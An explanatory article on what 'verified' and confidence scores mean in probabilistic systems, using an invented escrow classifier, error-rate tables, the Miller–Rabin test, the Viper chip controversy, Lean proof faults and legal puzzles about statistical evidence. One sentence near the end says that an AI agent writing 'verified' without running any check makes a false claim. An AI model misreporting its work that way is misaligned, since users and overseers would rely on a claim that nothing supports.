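# Interpreting verification claims and confidence scores in probabilistic automated systems

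## What are a verification claim and a confidence score?

A verification claim is a yes-or-no statement that a person or machine has checked something and found it true, such as "identity verified", "payment confirmed" or "all tests passed". A confidence score is a number that a system attaches to one of its outputs, such as the 97% beside a face match or a suggested diagnosis. Automated systems often turn scores into claims by computing a score from the evidence they receive and reporting "verified" if it reaches a fixed cut-off. Other programs and people then act on the report, often without looking at the score or the evidence behind it.

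Medicine, computer science and engineering use conflicting terms for the mistakes such systems make, so it helps to define the terms using a single example.

### The escrow service

Suppose an escrow service holds a buyer's money until the seller's parcel is delivered, then pays the seller. The courier uploads a photo of the parcel at the buyer's door, and the courier's phone supplies a location record. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, uses both to produce a score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.9 or higher, the service marks the delivery "verified", which releases the money in an irreversible transfer.

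The service is invented, but developers have built similar ones. Circle's *How to Build a Payments App with Instant, Low-Cost Payouts* (2025), a guide from the company that issues the digital dollar USDC, describes an escrow application for freelance work. A client locks USDC in a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. The freelancer uploads the work, an AI model compares it with the written agreement, and a match triggers payment. Circle's Corey Cooper presented the application in a talk. According to AI Engineer's *Automating Escrow with USDC and AI* (2025), the work in the talk was a marketing image, and a simple scoring system determined whether confidence was high enough to pay. Cooper gave neither the threshold nor any measurement of accuracy. In NeuroCart, a hackathon entry in Chainlink's *All projects*, Anthropic's Claude model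 scores each job from 0 to 100, and a score of 80 or more releases the payment.

Everyday speech runs together several things that the escrow service keeps in different places.

| Term | Meaning | In the escrow service |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The state of the world that the claim is about | The parcel has reached the buyer |
| Specification | The explicit condition that the check tests | A photo shows the parcel at the buyer's door, and the phone was near the address |
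| Score | The number that the system attaches to the case | 0.98 |
| Verdict | The yes or no that results from comparing the score with a threshold | Yes, because 0.98 is above 0.9 |
| Action | What follows from the verdict | The money goes to the seller |

The check is the whole procedure that produces the verdict from the photo and the location record. The system gives a yes when the score is at or above the threshold.

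### Outcome and specification

A courier can photograph the parcel on the doorstep, pick it up again and drive off. The photo is genuine and the location is right, so the claim meets the specification even though the buyer has no parcel. A better classifier would not help, because the existing one applied the specification correctly. The service would have to change the specification, for instance by requiring a code that only the buyer has.

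Many tests have this gap by design. A pregnancy test detects a hormone in urine because the hormone is easy to measure and usually accompanies pregnancy. Some tumours produce the same hormone, so the test can be positive without a pregnancy. The escrow service checks for a photo and a location because it can collect those cheaply and cannot post an observer at every door.

A forged photo is a different kind of failure. *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) describes an order in Austin, Texas, that a driver for the delivery platform DoorDash accepted and immediately marked as delivered, with an AI-generated image of the food at the customer's front door. The customer found the fraud by looking at the actual door, then posted the image beside a photo of the door, which looked nothing like it. DoorDash banned the driver and refunded the customer. There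 was no parcel at the door, so the claim did not meet a specification like the one above. A classifier that accepted the image would have failed at its own task, so a better check could help in this case.

Someone can also get the record without passing any check. Between November 2020 and February 2021, five people caused DoorDash to pay more than $2.5 million for deliveries that never occurred, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Members Of Conspiracy To Steal More Than $2.5 Million From DoorDash Sentenced*. According to prosecutors' statements cited in the Associated Press' *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025), one of them placed expensive orders from customer accounts and used an employee's credential to assign them to driver accounts that the group controlled. The group used those accounts to report the orders as delivered, and DoorDash's systems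 paid. He then switched the same orders from "delivered" back to "in process" to repeat the process. The case isn't evidence about classifiers, since the conspirators had inside access to the software, but it shows how completely a payment system can depend on a status field.

### How a classifier arrives at a score

To build the escrow classifier, developers start from past claims whose outcomes are now known. Each claim has a photo and a location record as inputs, and a label, "delivered" or "not delivered". The classifier is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out arbitrary, so the scores are useless at first. The training program computes a score for each past claim and compares it with the label to calculate a penalty. A common penalty, cross-entropy, is −ln(s) for a delivered parcel with score s and −ln(1 − s) for an undelivered one. A score of 0.98 gives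 a penalty of 0.02 if the parcel arrived and 3.9 if it did not. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats the process many times.

Suppose a very small classifier uses only two inputs: m, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the photo matches a parcel at the buyer's door, and d, the distance in metres between the phone and the address. Training might end with

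z = 1 + 4m − 0.05d

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where the second line squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. A good photo (m = 0.9) from 10 metres away gets a score of 0.98. The same photo from 100 metres away gets 0.40. An honest courier among tall buildings, whose phone misplaces the delivery by 60 metres, gets 0.83 and falls short of the threshold. A classifier that reads the image itself may have millions of weights in place of these three, but the developers arrive at them in the same general way.

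Once training ends, the score depends only on the inputs and the weights, and the weights depend on the past cases. If one courier leaves the parcel and another photographs it and takes it away, and both produce m = 0.9 and d = 10, both claims score 0.98 because the inputs don't capture the difference. Different past cases would have produced different weights, and the same photo would then have scored differently even though nothing at the door had changed. Some checks, including those that use large language models, also add randomness, so the same photo can get different scores on two runs for reasons unrelated to the parcel.

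A score is therefore closer to a summary of how past cases with similar inputs turned out than to an observation of the outcome, and it is limited by those cases. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a classifier that reads handwritten zip codes. Its scores for the digits 0 to 9 must sum to one, so even if a bug has splattered across the page, it has to divide the full score among the ten digits. Adding a "none of the above" option is hard because developers lack data covering everything that could fall under it. The escrow classifier has the same problem. It gives a score to a black frame from a broken camera, and to an AI-generated image of a doorstep. If all its training cases date from before couriers could make such images, its weights were not fitted to any of them. Distribution shift is a difference of this kind between the cases a system learned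 from or was tested on and the cases it now receives.

Rudner and Toner also point out that the training penalty discourages confident errors on the training cases to some extent, but does not necessarily produce calibrated scores. Scores are calibrated when, for example, 80% of the cases marked 80% turn out to be true.

The labels are records too, and somebody had to decide what counts as "delivered". If the service applies that label to every claim that no buyer disputed, the classifier learns to predict disputes. If a buyer was abroad for a month and never complained, their order goes into the training data as a successful delivery.

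### Threshold, verdict and error rates

The service turns a score into a yes or a no by choosing a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 in the small classifier above, the service would have paid the honest courier among the tall buildings, but it would also have accepted every false claim with a score between 0.8 and 0.9. If the classifier stays the same, lowering the threshold can only add acceptances, both right and wrong, and raising it can only remove them. The training data do not settle where the threshold should be, because that depends partly on how harmful each kind of error is, which has to be judged outside the classifier. Google's machine learning course warns that a threshold of 50% gives bad results in a spam filter if only 0.01% of emails are spam, or if losing a legitimate email is worse than letting spam in.

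The same course states that the probability score "is not reality, or ground truth", and compares the two in a confusion matrix. *From Probabilities to Classification*, a chapter of DS100's data science textbook, explains that this table compares a model's predictions with the actual outcomes. Suppose the escrow service checks 100,000 delivery claims, of which 2,000 are false. The check passes 99% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones.

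| | Parcel reached the buyer | Parcel did not reach the buyer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verdict yes: "verified", money released | 97,020 | 100 | 97,120 |
| Verdict no: money held | 980 | 1,900 | 2,880 |
| Total | 98,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |

A false acceptance is a yes for a parcel that did not arrive, and there are 100 of those. A false rejection is a no for a parcel that did, and there are 980. Four rates follow from the table:

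- The base rate is the share of all submitted claims in which the outcome holds: 98,000 of 100,000, or 98%.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of yes verdicts among claims where the outcome did not hold: 100 of 2,000, or 5%.
- The false rejection rate is the share of no verdicts among claims where the outcome did hold: 980 of 98,000, or 1%.
- The false discovery rate is the share of claims where the outcome did not hold among those that got a yes: 100 of 97,120, or about 0.1%.

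People easily confuse the false acceptance rate with the false discovery rate because both fractions have the same numerator, the 100 false claims that passed the check. The false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that pass the check, here 5%. The false discovery rate is the share of deliveries marked "verified" whose claims are false, here 0.1%, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the check.

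Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 98.9% here. That is only slightly better than the 98% a service would get by marking every claim "verified" without opening any photos, and such a service would pay all 2,000 false claims. DS100 notes that accuracy alone is often a poor way to judge a model when one class is much rarer than the other.

Other fields use other names for these quantities. In medicine, the base rate is called prevalence, sensitivity is one minus the false rejection rate, and specificity is one minus the false acceptance rate. Computer scientists use "precision" for one minus the false discovery rate. The meaning of "false positive" depends on what counts as positive. If "positive" means that the delivery passed, a false positive is a false acceptance. A fraud team looking for bad claims may instead use "positive" for an alarm, in which case its false positives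 are the 980 honest deliveries that the check rejected.

In daily operation the service has only the totals on the right of the table, 97,120 yes and 2,880 no. Its log cannot be used to distinguish the 100 wrong payments from the 97,020 right ones. Filling in the two middle columns takes evidence from another source, such as a call to the buyer. Yet the service publishes each yes as a verification claim. The buyer sees "delivery verified", which is a claim about the parcel, although the computation established only that a score was at least 0.9.

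### From verdict to action

The code in Circle's guide separates the verdict from the action. The function that releases the money tests whether the request comes from the AI agent's account and whether the funds are in escrow, but it does not test the work. After a payment, the contract moves to a "closed" stage, and the function that refunds the client can no longer run. The contract carries out wrong verdicts as reliably as right ones, so the accuracy of the arrangement depends on the check of the work. In the current version of Circle's sample, which Arc documents, a failed evaluation sends the money back to the client. In NeuroCart, a score below 80 refunds the client and also takes collateral that the AI agent doing the work had put up.

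Ordinary bank transfers can be just as final. The United States has two instant-payment systems, the FedNow Service and RTP. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services* lists payments on both as irrevocable, with a limit of $10 million per transaction as of September 2025. Customers can recall most other kinds of mistaken payment before the bank processes them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fraud and instant payments*, but an instant payment completes in seconds and the recipient can withdraw the money immediately. An action is irreversible, as the term is used here, if nobody can undo its effects or if undoing them would be far more burdensome than waiting. Courts ordered the DoorDash conspirators to pay restitution, but only after an FBI investigation and guilty pleas, and the last sentencing came about five years after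 the payments.

A person who reads "verified" before paying a claim can look at the photo again, call the buyer or wait until tomorrow, and may catch a mistake. If software pays on the verdict alone, nobody has the chance to check first, and the same error can be repeated across thousands of similar claims before anyone notices it.

When an audience member raised the unreliability of language models, Cooper advised having the agent assemble the payments it rates as ready, with its reasons, and leaving final approval to a payments professional. He also said nobody should put the sample application into production as it stands.

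## What can "verified" mean when a system works with probabilities?

The escrow service marks a delivery "verified" when a score reaches 0.9. Mathematicians use the same word for statements they have proved, and other fields use it for results of very different strength.

| Use of "verified" | What happened | How the claim can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logical proof | Someone derived a statement from axioms by fixed rules | The derivation contains a mistake, or the statement does not describe the thing people care about |
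| Randomised test with a proved error bound | A program ran a test that passes bad cases with a probability below a known limit | The test passes a bad case, at a rate no higher than the limit |
| Empirical test | Someone compared a system's outputs with observations | The system errs, at a rate that only observation can estimate |
| Biometric comparison | A program compared a face, fingerprint or voice with one stored record | The program accepts an impostor or rejects the right person |

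In biometrics, verification means comparing a sample with one person's stored record, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's. The comparison is called verification even when the faces don't match. Identification is the separate task of searching a whole database for the person a face belongs to. "Identity verified" on a bank's screen therefore means that a similarity score cleared a threshold, though a customer may well take it for something closer to proof.

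### A test with a proved error bound

Programs that create encryption keys often need prime numbers hundreds of digits long. Checking that a number this large is prime by trying every possible divisor would take far too long, so many of these programs use the Miller–Rabin test, which relies on random choices.

To test an odd number n, the program writes n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd. It picks a random number a between 2 and n − 2, computes the remainder of a^d on division by n, and then squares that remainder up to s − 1 times, keeping only the remainder each time. n passes the round if the first value is 1 or if any value is n − 1. A prime n always passes because a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1. A chain of squarings that leads to 1 must therefore start at 1 or go through n − 1.

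The Miller–Rabin primality test can pass a composite number such as 221, which is 13 × 17. Since 220 = 2² × 55, the test chooses a number a and computes a⁵⁵ and a¹¹⁰ modulo 221. With a = 137, the two values are 188 and 205, so 221 fails and is certainly composite. With a = 174, they are 47 and 220, and 221 passes because the second value is one less than 221. Only four of the 218 possible choices of a make 221 pass.

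Many composites pass as rarely as 221, and the proof shows that even in the worst case, an odd composite passes for at most a quarter of the choices. With 20 independent rounds, the probability that an odd composite passes them all is at most (1/4)^20, or about 9 in 10^13.

That figure limits the false acceptance rate, the share of composites that pass. The chance that a number which passed is composite also depends on what numbers people submit. Suppose a program draws random odd numbers of 1,024 binary digits, of which about 1 in 355 is prime. There are then 354 composites for every prime, so the bound allows about 3 × 10^−10 composites to pass for each prime that does, which is still negligible but some 350 times the figure of 9 in 10^13. After a single round, the bound alone would allow 88 composites for each prime. Real key generators do far better, because most large composites fail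 for nearly every choice of a. But if someone submits only composites, every number that passes is composite, however many rounds the program runs.

The bound also requires that the choices of a be random and independent, and that the processor do the arithmetic correctly. For example, 2,047 is 23 × 89, but it passes whenever a = 2, so running the test twenty times with a = 2 provides no more evidence than running it once.

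The limit of one quarter follows from the structure of composite numbers. No theorem gives a similar limit for couriers, because nothing fixes in advance what a dishonest courier will photograph. The escrow service can only learn its error rates by finding out what happened to actual parcels.

### What agreement with observations can establish

Some scientists think a system that works with probabilities should never be called verified. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) objected to modellers in their own field using the word for simulations of groundwater and of a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada.

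In the dictionary sense, to verify a statement is to establish that it is true. That is possible only in a closed system, where people have independently established that every component is correct. Proofs in logic and mathematics meet this condition because the meanings of the symbols are fixed. A groundwater model does not meet it, because its inputs include properties of rock that nobody has measured everywhere, and the measurements themselves rest on assumptions about instruments and chemistry.

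Comparing a model with data cannot prove the model true. Suppose a writer says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." A visitor who finds the writer at home the next day cannot conclude that it is raining, since the writer may have stayed in on a sunny day. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Treating a successful prediction as proof of a model is the same mistake, because a different model might predict the same data, or two errors in one model might cancel out. Successful predictions can only confirm a model, meaning they make it more probable, and varied predictions do so more than similar ones.

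The escrow check relies on the same kind of inference. It treats a photo of the parcel at the door as evidence of delivery, and it fails in the same way if the courier then takes the parcel away.

Oreskes and colleagues also describe a practice familiar to people who build classifiers, in which modellers fit a model to half of their data and "verify" it on the other half. The fit on the second half is usually poor, so the modellers adjust the model again, which makes the supposed verification part of the fitting. The paper also cites a review of five studies that compared older models' forecasts with later events, in which no model had predicted the future accurately. Its subject is the earth sciences, but Oreskes and colleagues add in passing that the same is no doubt true of many artificial intelligence models.

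The logic is sound, but it requires certainty, which hardly anyone expects of a delivery service. The argument also applies mainly to general claims, such as that a model will be right in cases nobody has examined. Whether one parcel reached one buyer is a particular fact, which someone can check by knocking on the door and asking to see the parcel. The buyer could lie, so this is not proof either, but it depends on far fewer assumptions than the photo does. The argument is therefore stronger against "our classifier is verified" than against "we verified this delivery", provided that someone really looked.

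### Proof and the running program

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can guarantee how a running program will perform, even though people write programs in formal languages. He was disagreeing with the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who held that one can in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. Fetzer reasoned that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, and people can know what it will do only through experience, which leaves some uncertainty.

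In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous." They accused him of attacking a straw man, saying that specialists had already set out the limits of proof in many technical papers. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had published the view he was attacking. He also denied having called verification useless. He said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

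Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, traced much of the quarrel to a confusion between a mathematical model and the thing it models. A proof of correctness is about the model, and whether the machine behaves like the model is a question of fact. The same is true of all applied mathematics, which people still use to build bridges. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, because people design computers and understand them well.

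Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argued that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who thinks proof makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of its functions, still test the code that the proof takes for granted, the system's speed, and whether its interface is what they intended. Paulson adds that the bugs people find in such systems tend to be in the unverified parts. He also argues that testing alone would not be enough, because software can fail on one exact combination of inputs after working on all the others.

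Both sides of this dispute accept that a proof applies to the physical machine only on the assumption that the machine matches the model. They disagree mainly about whether anyone was claiming more than that. By the time Fetzer's article appeared, a company was selling a microprocessor with such a claim.

### The Viper microprocessor

Researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence, designed the Viper processor for uses such as aircraft and nuclear plant control, where a fault could kill people. They kept it simple so that mathematicians could reason about it. Promotional material described it as the first processor on the market with both a formal specification "and a proof that the chip conforms to it". *New Scientist* called it "the mathematically perfect chip", according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints a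 1991 article of his.

The designers described Viper at four levels of detail, from a list of what each instruction should do (the top-level specification) down to individual logic gates. They planned to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above. The laboratory hired Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, to do the upper part of the proof with a theorem-proving program. Her paper *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) explains how far the work had got. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), written for NASA, reviews all the levels.

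| Link | State of the work |
|---|---|
| Top-level specification to major-state machine, which breaks instructions into steps | Complete machine-checked proof, which treated the arithmetic unit as an unopened box |
| Top-level specification to block model, which shows the main components | Cohn derived what the block model does for each instruction, but did not complete a proof that this matches the specification |
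| Block model to logic gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns, and no proof that these cover every case |
| Logic gates to physical chip | Outside the reach of proof |

Even the finished part could not cover what happens when an operator resets the chip or when the memory fails to respond, because the top-level specification did not describe those events. Cohn also found errors in the designers' specifications that were not in the chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. Her own first formal description of the block model swapped the names of two lines. She deduced plausible results from it and found the mistake only by chance inspection.

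Brock and Hunt concluded that the Viper chip "has not been formally verified". They also wrote that it had been verified in the traditional engineering sense, meaning that people had simulated it extensively and checked it informally. The advertisements had used "verified" in the stronger, formal sense.

Customers had spent money relying on the claim that Viper's design was proved. Teknis, an Australian company, was using Viper in a control system for railway crossings. A *Computer Weekly* article reproduced in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) reports that Teknis threatened legal action for misrepresentation, and that the ministry answered that it was "a matter of interpretation of the words". Charter Technologies, the British firm that held the licence to sell Viper's software tools, sued the ministry in January 1991, alleging negligent misrepresentation because nobody had proved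 the design, according to a report from *The Independent* reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991). The ministry denied the allegations. Charter stopped trading that May and dropped the case, so no court ruled on what counts as a proof.

MacKenzie notes that nobody had found a fault in the chips. He also notes an argument in the designers' favor, that most published mathematics is not fully formal either, so demanding complete formal proof may be too strict. This is a fair point about the word "proof", but it does little to justify the advertisements. Arithmetic is most of what a buyer of a microprocessor pays for, and at the time nobody had proved the chips' arithmetic correct, either formally or by the looser standard of published mathematics.

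### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Proof checkers have improved a lot since then. Mathematicians now write statements and proofs in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The kernel can still accept a proof of the wrong statement if the formal version differs from what the mathematician intended.

Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, describes a case from a project on prime numbers. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had translated an inequality into Lean, and AlphaProof, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, quickly proved it. But the translation used whole-number division, which rounds down, so Lean evaluated 3/2 as 1 and read n^(3/2) as n^1. The proof was correct, but the statement it proved was not the intended one. Tao blamed himself for not reviewing the translation carefully enough, approved a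 corrected statement, and reopened the problem. He called the mistake a minor speedbump, since it would have surfaced when someone tried to use the result. He added that a human might have noticed the statement was suspiciously easy to prove.

Similar defects appear in the collections of problems that researchers use to measure AI provers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of five such collections and their variants, reports 4,833 findings from automatic checks. A machine could certify 398 of them, including theorems that are false as stated and theorems that hold only because their assumptions can never be met. Lean cannot test whether a statement matches someone's intention, so that test has to be done outside Lean. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, count a translation as faithful if Lean accepts it and two language models from different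 developers agree that it has the intended meaning. This does not weaken the proof, but its link to the original question rests on an empirical test by two fallible models.

The checker can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean displayed as checked. A function for cutting up text gave an empty result under Lean's logical definition but a non-empty one when the compiled code ran. These results contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The trick needed an extra axiom under which Lean accepts its compiler's results, and anyone who listed the proof's axioms in Lean would have seen it. An earlier flaw was in the kernel itself and, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), allowed a malicious program to get a proof of any theorem accepted.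 Developers have fixed both faults. Fetzer was right that a proof checker is a running program, but these faults took deliberate effort to exploit, whereas Tao's mistranslation happened in ordinary work.

### Should fallible systems drop the word?

Oreskes and colleagues would drop the word "verified". They argue that it suggests an either-or result when support comes in degrees, and that such affirmative language discourages further scrutiny. They prefer neutral descriptions of how closely a model fits the data and how it compares with other models.

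However, a program that releases money needs a yes or a no, and some word has to stand for the yes. Any replacement for "verified" would soon have the same problem. "Confirmed", which Oreskes and colleagues use for partial support, already appears on payment screens as a plain yes. Cohn wanted to keep "verified" as long as people qualify and explain it. *VIPER project*, a later summary of the work on the chip, qualifies the claim with one adjective by referring to a "partial proof of correctness".

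A formal theorem includes its assumptions, but Cohn noticed that they are easily left out of advertising and informal summaries. A buyer who sees only a green tick gets little help from a technical manual that explains what "verified" means.

It seems better to keep the word "verified" but apply it only to what was checked. The escrow service has checked a photo and a location, so it can say "delivery photo and location verified". "Delivery verified" would claim more than the service checked. Philosophers disagree about whether a high enough probability would entitle the service to say flatly that the parcel arrived, but the narrower wording is accurate either way. If nobody has measured the error rate, "checked" is a better word, since it means only that someone or something looked and doesn't imply that the check is reliable. An AI agent that writes "verified" without running any check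 makes a false claim under any meaning of the word.

### What a complete claim states

Narrower wording still leaves out how good the check is. A complete verification claim has six parts. They are shown here for a prime number and for a hypothetical escrow delivery that uses the error rates given earlier.

| Part | Prime number | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The number is prime | The parcel has reached the buyer |
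| Specification | The number passes 20 Miller–Rabin rounds | A photo shows the parcel at the buyer's door, and the phone was near the address |
| Method | A named program that picks a new random a for each round | A named version of the classifier, with a threshold of 0.9 |
| Evidence | The number, the 20 values of a and the results | The photo, the location record and the score of 0.98 |
| Error rate | At most 9 in 10^13 composites pass, and no prime fails | 5% of false claims pass and 1% of true claims fail, measured on past claims that staff checked by calling buyers |
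| Conditions | The choices are random and independent, and the arithmetic is correct | Couriers and photos resemble those in the test, and nobody removes the parcel after the photo |

Listing the outcome and the specification separately lets a reader see how they differ. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) recommended publishing the formal statement in a separate file from the proof so that everyone can agree on what is to be proved. An escrow service could similarly show the buyer and seller its definition of "delivered" before either commits money.

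The evidence should let someone else repeat the check. Cohn reported a proposal for a standard format that would let one laboratory check another's proofs by machine, since checking a proof is easier than finding one. For a delivery check to be repeatable, the photo should be kept as well as the score.

An error rate should come with its denominator, because the false acceptance rate and the false discovery rate can differ widely, as the 5% and 0.1% in the escrow example show. The conditions should also list what the check did not cover. Viper's advertisements, for example, did not mention that the check left out resets.

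Few people will read six fields on a phone screen, but software can read them. If the service sends the fields with each "yes", the seller's bank can refuse to release a large payment when the error rate was measured on an older version of the classifier, or when the test included no AI-generated photos.

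## Does a high probability justify saying that something is so?

Suppose the escrow service knew that a score of 0.99 meant a 99% chance that the parcel had arrived. It could report that chance, or it could say outright that the parcel had arrived. Philosophers disagree about when, if ever, a high probability justifies saying outright that something is so.

The simplest answer is the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, which holds that it is rational to believe a statement outright if and only if it is rational to believe it to a degree above some threshold close to but below 1. The service applies a rule of the same form when it says "verified" at 0.9 or higher. Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, notes that the thesis looks innocuous but conflicts with two other principles that seem just as hard to deny.

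### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg demonstrated the conflict in 1961. *A Review of the Lottery Paradox* presents his example with 1,000 tickets, exactly one winner, and a threshold of 99%. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so the Lockean thesis permits the belief, for each ticket, that it will lose. Anyone who combines these beliefs concludes that no ticket will win, while also knowing that one will.

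Three principles together produce the contradiction:

- It is rational to believe whatever is probable above the threshold.
- If it is rational to believe A and rational to believe B, it is rational to believe "A and B".
- It is never rational to believe something one knows to be contradictory.

Kyburg gave up the second principle. The chance that k particular tickets all lose is 1 − k/1000. That is 99.1% for nine tickets and exactly 99% for ten, so the probability that ten particular tickets all lose does not exceed the threshold, even though the probability that any one of them loses does. Many Bayesians, who describe opinions entirely in terms of degrees of belief, give up the first principle instead.

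Raising the threshold doesn't help, because even at 99.9999% the paradox returns in a lottery with two million tickets. Some philosophers have tried to keep the first principle by adding formal exceptions for cases like lotteries. Douven and Williamson (2006), in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, showed that a broad class of these repairs amounts to saying that a probability of 1 is enough for acceptance, which is no use to a system that can err. Any threshold below 1 also looks arbitrary. Rosanna Keefe asks why it should be 0.75 and not 0.749, and answers that belief is vague and has borderline cases, but a payment program needs an exact number.

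The escrow service is in much the same position as Kyburg's ticket holder. In the earlier example, it marked 97,120 deliveries "verified", but 100 of those parcels had not arrived. Each claim was very probably true, but "everything we verified arrived" was false. This is acceptable if the service follows Kyburg and does not combine its verdicts. But software often combines them. If a payment depends on ten conditions, each 99% probable, the chance that all ten hold may be as low as 90%, and a program that receives only a "yes" for each condition, without its probability, cannot calculate this.

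### The gatecrasher

A puzzle from law arises even for a single belief. In Blome-Tillmann's version, from *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, the organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 300 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody has a stub to prove they paid. They pick John at random from the crowd and sue him for getting in without paying. Civil courts in most common-law countries ask only whether a claim is more likely true than false, and this one is 70% probable. Yet courts routinely reject such claims, and most people think they should. If the organisers could win against John, they could also win against everyone else in the seats, including the 300 who paid.

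Suppose instead that a police officer testifies that she saw John climb the fence, and that her testimony also makes it 70% probable that he did. A court would find against him, although the risk of error would be the same as with the headcount. Philosophers call the headcount statistical evidence and the testimony individual evidence.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes an event where only ten of the 1,000 people attending paid. The chance that John, one of the attendees, gatecrashed is 99%, but convicting him on that basis still seems wrong.

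Judges have faced the same issue and have not been consistent. Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, describes a driver in Massachusetts who swerved into a parked car to avoid a bus she could not identify. She sued the only company with a bus line on that street. The state's highest court ruled against her in 1945. The judge said that the "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favoured her claim but were not enough. But Smith also cites convictions that rested on little more than a match in a DNA database.

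### What is the headcount missing?

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggested that the missing element is a causal connection. If John climbed the fence, that explains why the officer believes she saw him do it, but not why 700 people failed to pay. So if John is guilty, a court that finds against him because of the headcount is right only by luck. Thomson did not object to all statistical evidence. For example, an employer's intention to discriminate could explain both why the racial makeup of its workforce differs sharply from that of the local population and why it refused to hire a particular applicant.

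In Blome-Tillmann's counterexample, the defendant, John, climbed the fence first and the others followed him, but the court doesn't know this. His conduct did cause the headcount, yet the court has no better reason to find against him than before. Thomson could reply that jurors must be sure there is a connection, and these jurors have no reason to think there is one. That answers the example but leaves open how sure they must be, which is again a matter of degree.

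Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. If John had paid, the officer would probably not have testified against him, but the headcount would have been almost the same. They make the same point about a lottery. Someone who holds one of a million tickets does not know that it lost until they see the result. Checking the winning numbers in a newspaper gives them that knowledge, even if misprints leave the same one-in-a-million chance of error, because the newspaper would probably have printed the ticket's number if it had won.

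Smith objects that a court often cannot tell whether evidence is sensitive. The officer might have a grudge against John and have been ready to accuse him whatever he did. Her testimony would then be insensitive, but a court that knew nothing of the grudge could still reasonably rely on it. Statistical evidence can also be sensitive, as in Smith's example of a looter who takes a television only because he sees others doing it. Similarly, if John went in only because he saw a crowd climbing the fence, then without the crowd he would have gone home and nobody would have found him in the seats. The headcount would still not be a fair basis for finding against him.

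Smith's own proposal is that courts should require normic support in addition to a high probability. Evidence normically supports a conclusion if, given that evidence, the conclusion being false would require more explanation than its being true. If the officer is wrong, there must be some explanation, such as a lie or a resemblance between John and someone else. If John turns out to be one of the 300 who paid, there is nothing to explain, because some people in the seats did pay. A court can judge normic support from the evidence in front of it.

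Blome-Tillmann replies with the case of Luis, a 22-year-old political science student who attends a bullfight. Of the 1,000 people there, 700 did not pay, and anonymous activists left flyers claiming responsibility. Surveys show that 86% of people aged 20 to 25 disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83% of people with an academic background like his. If Luis paid, his presence would need an explanation, so the statistics normically support the claim that he gatecrashed. Finding against him on those statistics still seems unjust.

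DNA evidence raises a different problem for Smith. A match from a database search can be a coincidence that needs no further explanation, so Smith accepts that his standard would block convictions based on such a match alone. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, argues that if this evidence fails the standard, virtually all other evidence used at trial fails it too.

### Is the intuition mistaken?

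Attempts to explain why statistical evidence isn't good enough may all fail because it is good enough. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that reasons for belief unrelated to accuracy do not readily show that such evidence should be insufficient for legal responsibility. Enoch and colleagues, despite their work on sensitivity, also put accuracy first. They ask readers to choose which of two criminal justice systems their children will live under. In the first, courts convict only when they know the defendant is guilty, or think they do, while courts in the second don't meet this standard but convict fewer innocent people. They call choosing the first a kind of fetishism about knowledge, a charge they return to in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*.

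They still think courts have a practical reason to be wary of statistical evidence. If 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers and courts convict on that figure, John will be convicted whether or not he pays, so the law gives him no reason to pay. If courts rely on witnesses, paying makes a conviction much less likely.

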